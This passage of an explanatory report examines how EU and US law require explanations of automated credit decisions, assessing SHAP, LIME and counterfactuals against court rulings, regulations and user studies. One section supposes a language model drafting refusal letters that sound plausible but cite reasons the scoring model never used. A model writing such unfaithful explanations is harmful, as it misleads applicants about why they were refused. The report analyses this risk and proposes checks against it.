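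When people can start to use Article 86 is less clear. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a company could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody has a right under Article 86 before then. Until a court rules on this, relying on the earlier date is risky for applicants.

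The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them. It also proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. *Nicht alles hat Personenbezug* (2026), a March newsletter from the law firm Loschelder, described the changes to the right of access as still under discussion. The proposal would make it easier to automate credit decisions lawfully, but its effect on explanations is less clear. A credit bureau might call a request abusive if the applicant wanted evidence for a lawsuit, even though the GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision.

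The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. British courts may consider the CJEU's judgment in CK's case but do not have to follow it.

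### A SHAP list and the Court's wording

The CJEU did not discuss SHAP or LIME in CK's case. The table compares what the Court required or suggested with what an applicant would receive if a bureau answered a request with a list of SHAP values for the disputed score.

| Element of the judgment | What the list gives the applicant | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure and principles applied | How much each input moved the score away from an average | How the model combines the inputs, and why the bureau chose that average |
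| The result actually reached | An account of the disputed score, if the bureau explains the same model and data that produced it | A way to check that it did |
| Which personal data the bureau used | The names of the inputs, if the list is complete | Possibly accuracy, depending on the version of SHAP |
| A concise and intelligible form | A few numbers | An explanation of the scale and the reference population |
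| How different data would have changed the result (suggested) | Nothing reliable | The result of running the model on different data |

One version of SHAP can get the row on personal data wrong, even though that row looks like the easiest to satisfy. For example, a model might approve everyone who passes an income test and ignore where people live. Half of the reference population lives in one district, where 90 per cent pass the test, and half lives elsewhere, where 10 per cent pass. An applicant from elsewhere fails. The interventional calculation gives income −0.5 and address 0, which correctly shows that the address played no part. The conditional calculation gives income −0.3 and address −0.2, because learning the address lowers the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.1. An applicant who received the conditional figures would conclude that the bureau had used their address, and might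 complain about something it had not done.

If a bureau sends only the four largest values, the list is easier to read, but the applicant cannot tell which other data the bureau used. The bureau could solve this by listing all the data it used and giving values only for the most important items.

The hardest question is whether an approximation can satisfy the words "actually applied". A bureau could argue that it must. The Court ruled out both the formula and a full description of the steps, so any acceptable account of a complicated model will simplify it. The Court also cited official guidelines telling companies to find simple ways to convey the reasoning or criteria behind a decision. But Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" was simple too, and the Court required the bureau to explain how it had arrived at the contradictory result. A bureau may therefore leave out detail,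 but it may not describe a procedure it did not use. Exact SHAP values are true statements about the model, though only on a narrow question. LIME fits a separate model, whose rule the bureau never used to score anyone. A bureau that presents this rule as the reason for a score, without mentioning that the rule is an approximation or how well it fits, is much more exposed to challenge.

The German rulings make a bare SHAP list look even weaker. Like a SHAP list, SCHUFA's ratings from "++" to "–" showed how each kind of data had counted in one person's case, but the judges still wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at those ratings.

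SHAP values are more precise than pluses and minuses, and they show the relative size of each contribution. But they are not the weights the judges had in mind, because they vary with the person and the reference population. The bureau would still have to explain how it weighs the data types in general.

SHAP could help explain why one person received widely differing scores. If the bureau used the same model each time, it could take the person's earlier data as the reference and divide the change in the score among the items that had changed. If it had switched models, this comparison would not account for the difference, and the bureau would have to disclose the switch.

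A counterfactual explanation follows the Court's suggestion most closely, but a credit bureau can offer only part of one. It can tell CK how a different address or a longer credit history would have changed her score, but not whether the phone company would then have accepted her, unless it knows the company's cut-off.

### Matching methods to legal requirements

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from the GDPR, the duties of company directors, and the rules on product safety and liability. They concluded that each area of law calls for different properties, and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of them. The methods fell short mainly in correctness, also called faithfulness, and in estimating how confident a user can be in the explanation.

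Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more favourable to SHAP. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and the absence of false positives, which are features listed in an explanation that did not influence the output. They then decided which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, these are the absence of false positives and omissions, stability, a short list of features and, to a lesser extent, resistance to manipulation. SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME scores 0.40, mainly because its explanations are unstable and easy to manipulate.

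The ranking depends heavily on the scores Sovrano and colleagues assigned. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers then revised every one using the published literature. They gave exact SHAP values full marks for avoiding false positives and omissions, and 4 out of 5 for stability. Those marks are hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that a SHAP value of zero does not mean a feature has no effect, or with the credit dataset in which SHAP's top feature differed in 43 per cent of pairs of runs. If SHAP received the same stability score as LIME, its total would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would narrowly overtake it. Sovrano and colleagues tested how the ranking changed with the importance given to each legal requirement, but not with the methods' scores.

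They state that a high score does not prove compliance and is meaningful only relative to the other methods they tested. Their scoring also does not cover Article 86's requirement that the organisation explain what role the AI system played in the decision, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it and how often that happened. No explanation method can supply this information, because it depends on how the organisation works and not on the model.

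## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, applicants refused credit have been entitled to specific reasons from lenders since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, long before LIME or SHAP. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, so applicants don't have to show that it was automated, as they would under Article 15 of the GDPR. But the official instructions for choosing the reasons are written for scorecards that award points for each factor, and many newer models have no such points.

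### The duty to give specific reasons

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. It also requires them to explain any *adverse action*, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A notice of adverse action can either include the reasons or, according to the CFPB's text of the regulation, tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

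The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repayment. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example of such a factor.

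The reasons a lender must give also depend on which part of the procedure led to the refusal. Suppose a lender scores each application and a loan officer then reviews some of them. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes but the officer refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both. Some lenders also turn down everyone with a bankruptcy, whatever their score, and they must then name the bankruptcy. A SHAP calculation covers only the score, so a lender that relied on it for every refusal letter would give the wrong reasons to applicants refused by an officer or an automatic rule.

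### A second list for the credit score

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score from a consumer report in refusing someone must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. This rule also covers employers, landlords and insurers, whereas ECOA covers only creditors.

An applicant can therefore receive two different lists, and both can be correct. The credit score might be low because of late payments, while the lender, using its own model that also considers income, refused mainly because the loan was too large. A lender cannot use the key factors as its ECOA reasons, or merely say that it consulted a credit report. If it refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, it has to say so in the letter.

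The FCRA requires the key factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score, which assumes that they have a single order. SHAP's rankings can change from run to run when it is used with a small random sample, so a company using it this way would first need a rule for settling the order.

### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

The commentary does not require a single method for choosing reasons, but it describes two that are acceptable. In both, the main reasons are the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

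Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 150.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| Use of available credit | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Late payments | 75 | 75 | 0 | 65 | −10 |
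| Total | 150 | 200 | 50 | 225 | 75 |

The main reason for refusal is the use of credit under the first method and the length of the credit history under the second. A lender may state either reason in its letter. SHAP is therefore not the only method whose results depend on the comparison group, and US regulators have long accepted this dependence.

On a scorecard, SHAP gives the same results as these methods. If a model only adds up separate contributions, each SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the average for the reference population. With all applicants as that population, SHAP would produce the last column of the table with the signs reversed. A lender that switched to SHAP but kept its scorecard and comparison group would send the same letters.

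### Factors without points of their own

This agreement ends when factors interact. Suppose the lender adopts a model that deducts 40 extra points from anyone who has both a short credit history and heavy use of credit. Compared with a successful applicant who has neither, a refused applicant with both loses 5 points for the short history alone, 5 for credit use alone, 20 for inquiries and 40 for the combination. The commentary's methods require a score for each factor, but the model deducts the 40 points for two factors together.

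| How the lender assigns the 40 points | Credit history | Credit use | Inquiries | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each, as SHAP does here | 25 | 25 | 20 | Credit history and credit use |
| All to credit use | 5 | 45 | 20 | Credit use and inquiries |
| All to credit history | 45 | 5 | 20 | Credit history and inquiries |

Every row adds up to 70 points. The applicant could recover 45 of them by fixing either the credit history or the credit use, but no row lists 45 points for both.

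The averages also become harder to calculate. With a scorecard, the lender can work out the average points for each factor once, while developing the system, and reuse them for every letter. In the new model, a short history lowers some people's scores by 5 points and others' by 45, depending on their use of credit, so the lender needs a calculation like SHAP's for each applicant.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two methods it describes. For a model with interactions, neither method gives a result until someone divides up the 40 points, so the lender has no fixed result to match. This does not make SHAP unlawful, since the CFPB also states that various methods will meet the requirements. But the lender has to defend its reasons as accurate without an official calculation.

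The lender could instead give the combination as the reason in the letter, as in "short credit history together with heavy use of available credit". That would be accurate and would suggest to the applicant that improving either might help. An ordinary list of SHAP values gives one number per input and does not show the interaction between them, so the lender would have to measure it separately.

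### From attributions to a letter

The Wells Fargo researchers' applicant shows what happens to a set of attributions on the way to a refusal letter.

The lender first chooses whom to compare the applicant with. Nair and colleagues used one excellent applicant. The commentary's methods use people who just passed, or all applicants, so a lender that used one excellent applicant would have to show that this led to much the same reasons. The applicant does not know which comparison was used, so they cannot tell whether a listed factor separated them from a barely acceptable borrower or only from an ideal one.

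Next, the lender groups inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Otherwise, a model with several measures of card debt might divide the effect of debt among them, so that none ranked high enough to appear in the letter. But grouping can also hide a reason. If the number of cards with a balance counts 0.5 against an applicant and the total balance counts 0.4 in their favour, the group counts only 0.1 against them and may be left out of the letter. When a group does appear, the applicant still cannot tell which of its inputs mattered. Adding up the inputs' separate SHAP values also does not always give the same result as treating the group as one feature from the start.

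The lender then ranks the groups and discards any that favoured the applicant. The ranking does not show how much each group contributed. Credit age and inquiries made up about 95 per cent of the Wells Fargo applicant's gap, but in a letter with four reasons, balances and use of credit would look just as important. An applicant who responded by paying down a credit card would be addressing about 5 per cent of the gap.

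The lender's software matches each group to a *reason code*, which stands for a standard phrase. These phrases often imply which direction of change would have helped the applicant, but the attribution does not establish this. For example, "Insufficient credit experience" suggests that a longer history would have helped, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that a SHAP value can be a poor guide to how changing an input would affect the model's output. If no standard phrase suits an unusual input, the lender has to write a new one.

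The lender then keeps about four reasons. Regulation B sets no number, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must also include every principal reason. It is easy to do both for the Wells Fargo applicant, since two reasons cover nearly all of the gap. It is much harder if forty groups contribute 2.5 per cent each, because any four then cover only a tenth of the gap, and it is unclear whether any of the forty is a principal reason.

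Finally, the lender writes the reasons in sentences and can reduce the 1.925 for credit age to three words. The applicant does not learn how long a credit history would have been enough or how close the score was to the threshold.

Losing some of this detail is sensible, because few applicants would benefit from a table of log-odds. But a lender could keep the most useful part by adding one sentence, such as "The length of your credit history counted most, recent inquiries came second, and the other factors made little difference." Regulation B neither requires nor prohibits such a sentence.

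### Letters written by language models

Language models could make letters refusing credit much more readable. According to Evite and colleagues, financial institutions have begun experimenting with language models to turn SHAP values, rule outputs and lending policies into prose. This prose is intended for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers, so an applicant may hear the explanation from an employee instead of reading it in a letter.

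Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals in 2025, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable, but how easily staff could understand a system affected whether they trusted it, used it and could defend its results.

A language model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the scoring model. Suppose a language model receives the Wells Fargo applicant's figures and writes: "You have applied for credit several times recently, which suggests financial pressure. Waiting six months would improve your chances." The scoring model only counted inquiries and had no information about financial pressure. The applicant may have been comparing offers. The advice could also be wrong, because the scoring model counts inquiries over the past 12 or 24 months, so all of them might still count after six.

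If this text went into an adverse action notice, the lender would cite a factor that it never scored. Software can check whether every factor named in the text appears in the list of attributions. The unsupported claims in this example would be harder to catch, since both sentences are about inquiries, which were on the list. Evite and colleagues mention early evidence that language models answer questions about financial documents more accurately when they can consult the documents. This would help with questions about lending policy, but a policy document does not record what the credit model computed for one applicant.

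A lender could let the language model choose only from sentences its staff had approved. This would prevent most invented reasons, but the letter would be little more than a set of longer reason codes.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

For three years, the CFPB had official guidance on how the notice rules apply to black-box models. The agency took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

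The first endnote covers post-hoc explanations. Because these methods approximate a model, the agency said lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which it thought might be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not specify a test or an acceptable error, although the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders may not tick the closest item on the sample checklist if it is not the real reason. If a lender's model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be unacceptable, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to describe the type of shop or goods instead of writing "purchasing history".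 The circular cites a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the credit card company CompuCredit of reducing customers' credit limits partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They are among the 67 documents covered by its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and are also listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was also cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the guidance during its review.

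The withdrawal did not change the law, because the circulars had never imposed legal duties of their own. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all remain in place. ECOA still requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the decision (GovInfo). The rule against ticking the closest item also survives, because it comes from Regulation B's appendix. The withdrawal notice does not criticise the reasoning of either circular, and NCLC argues that lawyers can still use the analysis from withdrawn documents in court.

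A lender that takes false reasons from a badly fitting surrogate is therefore still breaking the law. But there is no longer an explicit official statement that lenders must be able to validate approximations. If a lender never tests its surrogate but its letters happen to be accurate, the surviving rules do not clearly penalise it for the missing test. However, state attorneys general, other federal regulators and, in some cases, borrowers can still challenge the letters, and the lender would have trouble proving that they were accurate.

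### Evidence from lending practice

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University examined whether commercial tools can meet this standard. They tested software from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models ranging from simple to complex. Their tests included checking whether the inputs a tool listed as reasons for a refusal really affected the model's prediction. Some tools reliably identified inputs that did, even for complex models, but none was best for every purpose. These results are good evidence against the view that post-hoc reasons are always unreliable, but they also mean that a lender cannot assume its refusal letters are accurate just because it bought a reputable tool.

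In January 2025, four months before it withdrew the circulars, the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders that used advanced scoring models, some with more than a thousand inputs. Examiners found that some lenders had not sufficiently checked their methods for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The agency had told lenders to test and validate these methods. With so many inputs, the grouping and ranking steps strongly affect which reasons the applicant receives.

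In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its automated underwriting for discriminatory effects and had broken the rules on explaining refusals. One of its models had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

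A refused applicant could have learned from a more accurate letter that their college counted against them, but not that this factor affected Black and Hispanic applicants more than others. Someone has to compare results across many applications to find that out.

### Proxies, new data and Colorado's law

Federal credit rules have since become less helpful for making that comparison. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, also called disparate impact, a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The other main changes concern special credit programmes and discouraging people from applying, so the duty to give reasons is unchanged.

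The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed the effects test. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule an invitation to discriminate and thought the courts might reject it. If the rule stands, refusal letters will become more important as evidence about discrimination under ECOA, but they are poorly suited to this because a lender could send every applicant accurate reasons and still rely on a factor closely correlated with race.

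Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has warned about such proxies for several years. In 2023, he said that banks were at greater risk of steering minority communities towards more expensive products when they could not understand how their models used data (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The warning in November 2026 was about rent and employment records, which lenders use to assess applicants but can also act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

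A refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender obtained a rental record. If it came from a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report, so the borrower knows where to dispute a mistake. But if the lender does not list rental history among its principal reasons, the borrower may not realise there is anything to dispute.

Colorado's amended AI law could help people who are refused credit from 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. A bank can list this data without a surrogate model, because it only has to record the original model's inputs.

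In Shanklin and colleagues' constructed case, the letter left out credit use, although a mistake in that figure would have mattered more than a mistake in either of the items it listed. With a full list of the data, the applicant could have checked the figure. For a model with a thousand inputs, the list would be too long for most people to check without guidance, so the principal reasons would still be useful as a place to start.

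## What an affected person can do with the explanation

An explanation can help people understand a refusal without helping them get it overturned or get a better decision next time. Experiments also suggest that people often overestimate how much they have learned from an explanation.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. All saw the six facts the bank had used, including the length of the loan and their five years in work. One group of 100 got no explanation. The other groups got Shapley values, a points system like a scorecard, or two counterfactuals giving the loan amount and the loan length at which the decision would have changed. Participants rated how well they could use what they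 had seen, then answered two test questions on each topic.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the application (1 to 7) | Correct on what to change (0 to 2) | Correct on what had counted for or against them (0 to 2) | Correct on other applications (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.56 |
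| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The Shapley group knew best which facts had counted for and against them. They also felt more able to improve their application than people with no explanation, but did hardly any better when asked how. This makes sense because Shapley values do not show what would happen if the facts changed. The counterfactual group had practically seen the answers to the questions on what to change, since these concerned the loan's amount and length. On other applications, they did worse than the group with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals may have drawn their attention away from the remaining facts.

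John-Mathews calls these results preliminary. One of the right answers was that asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 would have improved the chances of approval. Anyone who relied on common sense got this wrong, so the model's odd behaviour probably accounts for part of the Shapley group's low score.

In other experiments, participants used a model's advice rather than being subject to its decision. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a model's prediction. Feature scores and single counterfactuals did not significantly improve the estimates. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values did, but their advantage over single counterfactuals was small and not statistically significant. No explanation made participants significantly better at predicting the model's price for a house when that price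 was hidden. A refused applicant needs that skill to judge whether a changed application would succeed.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a study of 288 people deciding on eight loan requests. Counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature-based explanations did not, although participants found counterfactuals harder to understand. An explanation's apparent clarity is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps. The same caution applies to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which 128 participants rated charts explaining a model's predictions. When an AI system added a written explanation of the chart, average ratings of perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

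### Trust and the intention to appeal

Trust matters most when it affects whether someone challenges a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

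These are large changes, but the average participant was still slightly more inclined to appeal than not. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

The release does not mention any comparison between accurate and false explanations, or between correct and mistaken rulings. Participants could not have checked the explanation or the ruling, because the case was imaginary. The results therefore support the claim that explanations raise trust, but not the claim that they raise it only when a court deserves it. This matters because appeals are one of the main ways to correct a court's mistakes. If explanations mainly discouraged hopeless appeals, litigants would save time and money, but if they discouraged all appeals equally, more wrongful rulings would stand. Researchers could test which happens by giving some participants a ruling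 with a mistake they could spot.

Earlier experiments on AI judges had similar results. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. Beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case seemed to matter more than the chance to speak. So people care about accuracy, but they may judge it by how the procedure looks. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 participants, whether the AI's decision was favourable predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor.

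A court or lender could therefore give people an explanation that satisfies them more but makes them less likely to challenge a mistake. That would fit poorly with the Court of Justice's view that the main purpose of an explanation under the GDPR is to help people contest the decision.

### Getting a better decision next time

Lenders that want to help people reapply mostly use counterfactual explanations, which, unlike feature attributions, identify a change that would raise the applicant's score. Suppose an applicant is 8 points short of the pass mark on a scorecard. The scorecard gives 20 points to people whose oldest account is less than ten years old and 70 points to everyone else, and the average applicant gets 60. This applicant's oldest account is three years old, so credit age has an attribution of −40, the largest of any feature. Waiting another five years would add nothing, because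 the account would still be less than ten years old. Recent inquiries have an attribution of only −10, but reducing them to an average level would add 10 points, enough to pass.

Some counterfactuals require impossible changes, such as being three years younger. A lender can limit the search to things people can change, but one change often causes another. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their years with their employer to zero, which may count against them in the model. Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals often ignore such connections. Counterfactuals describe what would have to be different without explaining how to achieve it.

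Günther and colleagues wrote an example explanation card for a decision tree trained on old German loan data. The advice to one applicant is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card adds that this is certain to work only if the applicant does not also open a current account, and that a new job or another dependant could change the outcome. An applicant who received only the advice would have no reason to avoid opening a current account.

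Recourse can also improve a score without improving anything the lender cares about. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe recourse as changing both the decision and the fact behind it, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. They trained their own decision tree on German loan data and looked for the refused applicant who needed the smallest change. This person had asked for 1,344 marks. The tree would have approved a request for 1,382, but borrowing 38 marks more would hardly have made the applicant more likely to repay.

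Advice like this can stop working because people follow it. Suppose a lender tells refused applicants to save 100 marks, and many of them instead borrow the money from relatives for a week. People with just over 100 marks now default more often, so the lender's retrained model requires 500 marks. An applicant who spent a year saving 100 marks gets another refusal. Lenders also update their models for other reasons, such as a recession. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to lend to some people whom its new model classifies as bad risks.

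### Comparing the reasons with common sense

The applicant who asked for 1,344 marks might instead conclude that the model is wrong, since asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas described how explanations could support a challenge in this way. People compare the explanation with their intuitions about how the decision should be made, and a conflict suggests a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this the most detailed account of how explanations help people contest decisions, but they argue that such a conflict proves very little about the decision itself.

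Their argument begins with what would make a refusal wrong. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it sets a threshold τ and aims to approve anyone whose probability of repayment, p(x), is above it, where x stands for the facts about the applicant. It does not know this probability either, so it relies on a model's estimate, p̂, and on the facts in its file, x̃, which may contain mistakes. A refusal can therefore be wrong in either of these ways:

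- The applicant would in fact have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal *normatively* contestable.
- The true facts and the true probability supported approval, so p(x) > τ although p̂(x̃) ≤ τ. They call this refusal *epistemically* contestable.

To have the refusal overturned, the applicant has to show that one of these is true in their own case. LIME gave the loan amount a weight of +0.0614 for the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks, so larger loans tended to raise the model's estimate in similar cases. If the applicant is right that larger loans never make repayment more likely, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's estimate must be wrong for at least one case in the neighbourhood, provided the surrogate fits well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the term for the loan amount. But the wrong estimate may be for somebody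 else, and it may not have led to a wrong decision.

A variation on one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. Suppose an applicant's true probability of repayment equals their position, x, on an income scale from 0 to 1. For everyone above 0.5, the model wrongly estimates the probability as 2 − 2x, and the lender approves applicants with estimates above 0.85. An applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8 and is refused. LIME correctly shows that a higher income would lower the estimate, and the applicant rightly finds this absurd. But the true probability is 0.6, so the model's error raised the applicant's estimate, and the lender would have refused the loan even with a perfect model.

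Counterfactuals have the same limitation. The tree refused a loan of 1,344 marks and would have approved one of 1,382. It seems unlikely that both decisions are right, but the mistake could be the approval. Anchors, which produces if-then rules, also has this limitation when one of its rules conflicts with what people consider a good reason.

All of this assumes the intuition is correct, which it may not be. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes may come from unstable self-employment.

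In practice, an applicant may not be able to establish even the weaker conclusion. They would need to know how well the surrogate fits, and lenders rarely tell them. The proof also requires every altered copy to come from the applicant's neighbourhood, but LIME usually includes distant copies and gives them less weight.

The argument is sound but sets a high standard. The tree classified 68 per cent of the test cases correctly. Since 70 per cent of applicants in the data were good risks, a lender that approved everyone would have done slightly better. Freiesleben and colleagues grew the tree without limits as an example of a complex, overfitted model. An explanation that exposes a model this poor gives the applicant a good reason to demand that someone review the case, even if it does not prove that they should have got the loan.

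### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds that bear directly on the decision: predictive multiplicity, incorrect data and neglected evidence. With some invented facts added, the case of the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks can illustrate all three.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. A lender makes many choices when it trains a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the starting point for random numbers. Suppose it trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only such choices, and 60 refuse this applicant while 40 approve. At least 40 of the models must then be wrong about the applicant, whatever the right decision is. More generally, if the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose and the data are correct, then

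probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

This figure can never exceed 50 per cent, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal was probably wrong. It can also understate a strong case. If 90 of the 100 models approved the applicant and the lender used one of the other ten, the formula would give only 10 per cent, although the applicant would have a better argument than before. If all 100 refused, it would give zero, even if they had all learned the same mistake from the same data. Multiplicity is therefore a stronger argument for human review of the refusal than for automatic reversal.

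*Incorrect data* is a simpler ground. Suppose the lender's file lists no savings for an applicant whose bank statement shows 600 marks. The lender corrects the figure, reruns the model and gets an approval. It cannot then defend the original refusal without casting doubt on its own model. To use this ground, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants find out what the model predicts for a limited number of alternative inputs.

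*Neglected overruling evidence* applies when the data are correct but incomplete. Suppose the applicant has just signed a permanent employment contract, but the model has no input for it. The applicant can accept that the refusal followed from the facts the lender considered and still argue that the lender should have considered the contract too. Freiesleben and colleagues support this argument by proving that an ideal model with extra information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model without it.

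That proof applies to lenders who have the extra information on every applicant. In a dispute, though, applicants will send only the evidence that helps them. The lender also has no model that includes the contract, so someone has to judge how much difference it makes. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the applicant and lender to end up negotiating, with the applicant having to explain why the new fact matters. They think lenders should be most open to such evidence when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the applicant.

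Neither LIME nor SHAP can provide this evidence, because both describe how one model treated the facts it was given. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR may already entitle people to this evidence. They concede that training extra models and answering applicants' submissions would cost lenders money, and that access to the model could expose trade secrets.

### Enough to start a review

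Huang and Grote (August 2026) set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they count a decision as contestable if the person can show a serious possibility of error. The strange result about the loan amount might meet that standard. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a conflict with common sense can justify a review without being enough to overturn the decision.

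Huang and Grote are nevertheless pessimistic about counterfactuals, because the person may never receive the one they need. Suppose this is true of a rejected job applicant: "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". It is strong evidence for a complaint, whether or not the model's prediction was accurate. It therefore falls outside the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave ethical objections aside. But an employer that can choose which counterfactual to send is unlikely to choose this one.

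Thoroughly checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. Changing only the applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both would. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. Testing these combinations also misses discrimination through proxies such as postcodes.

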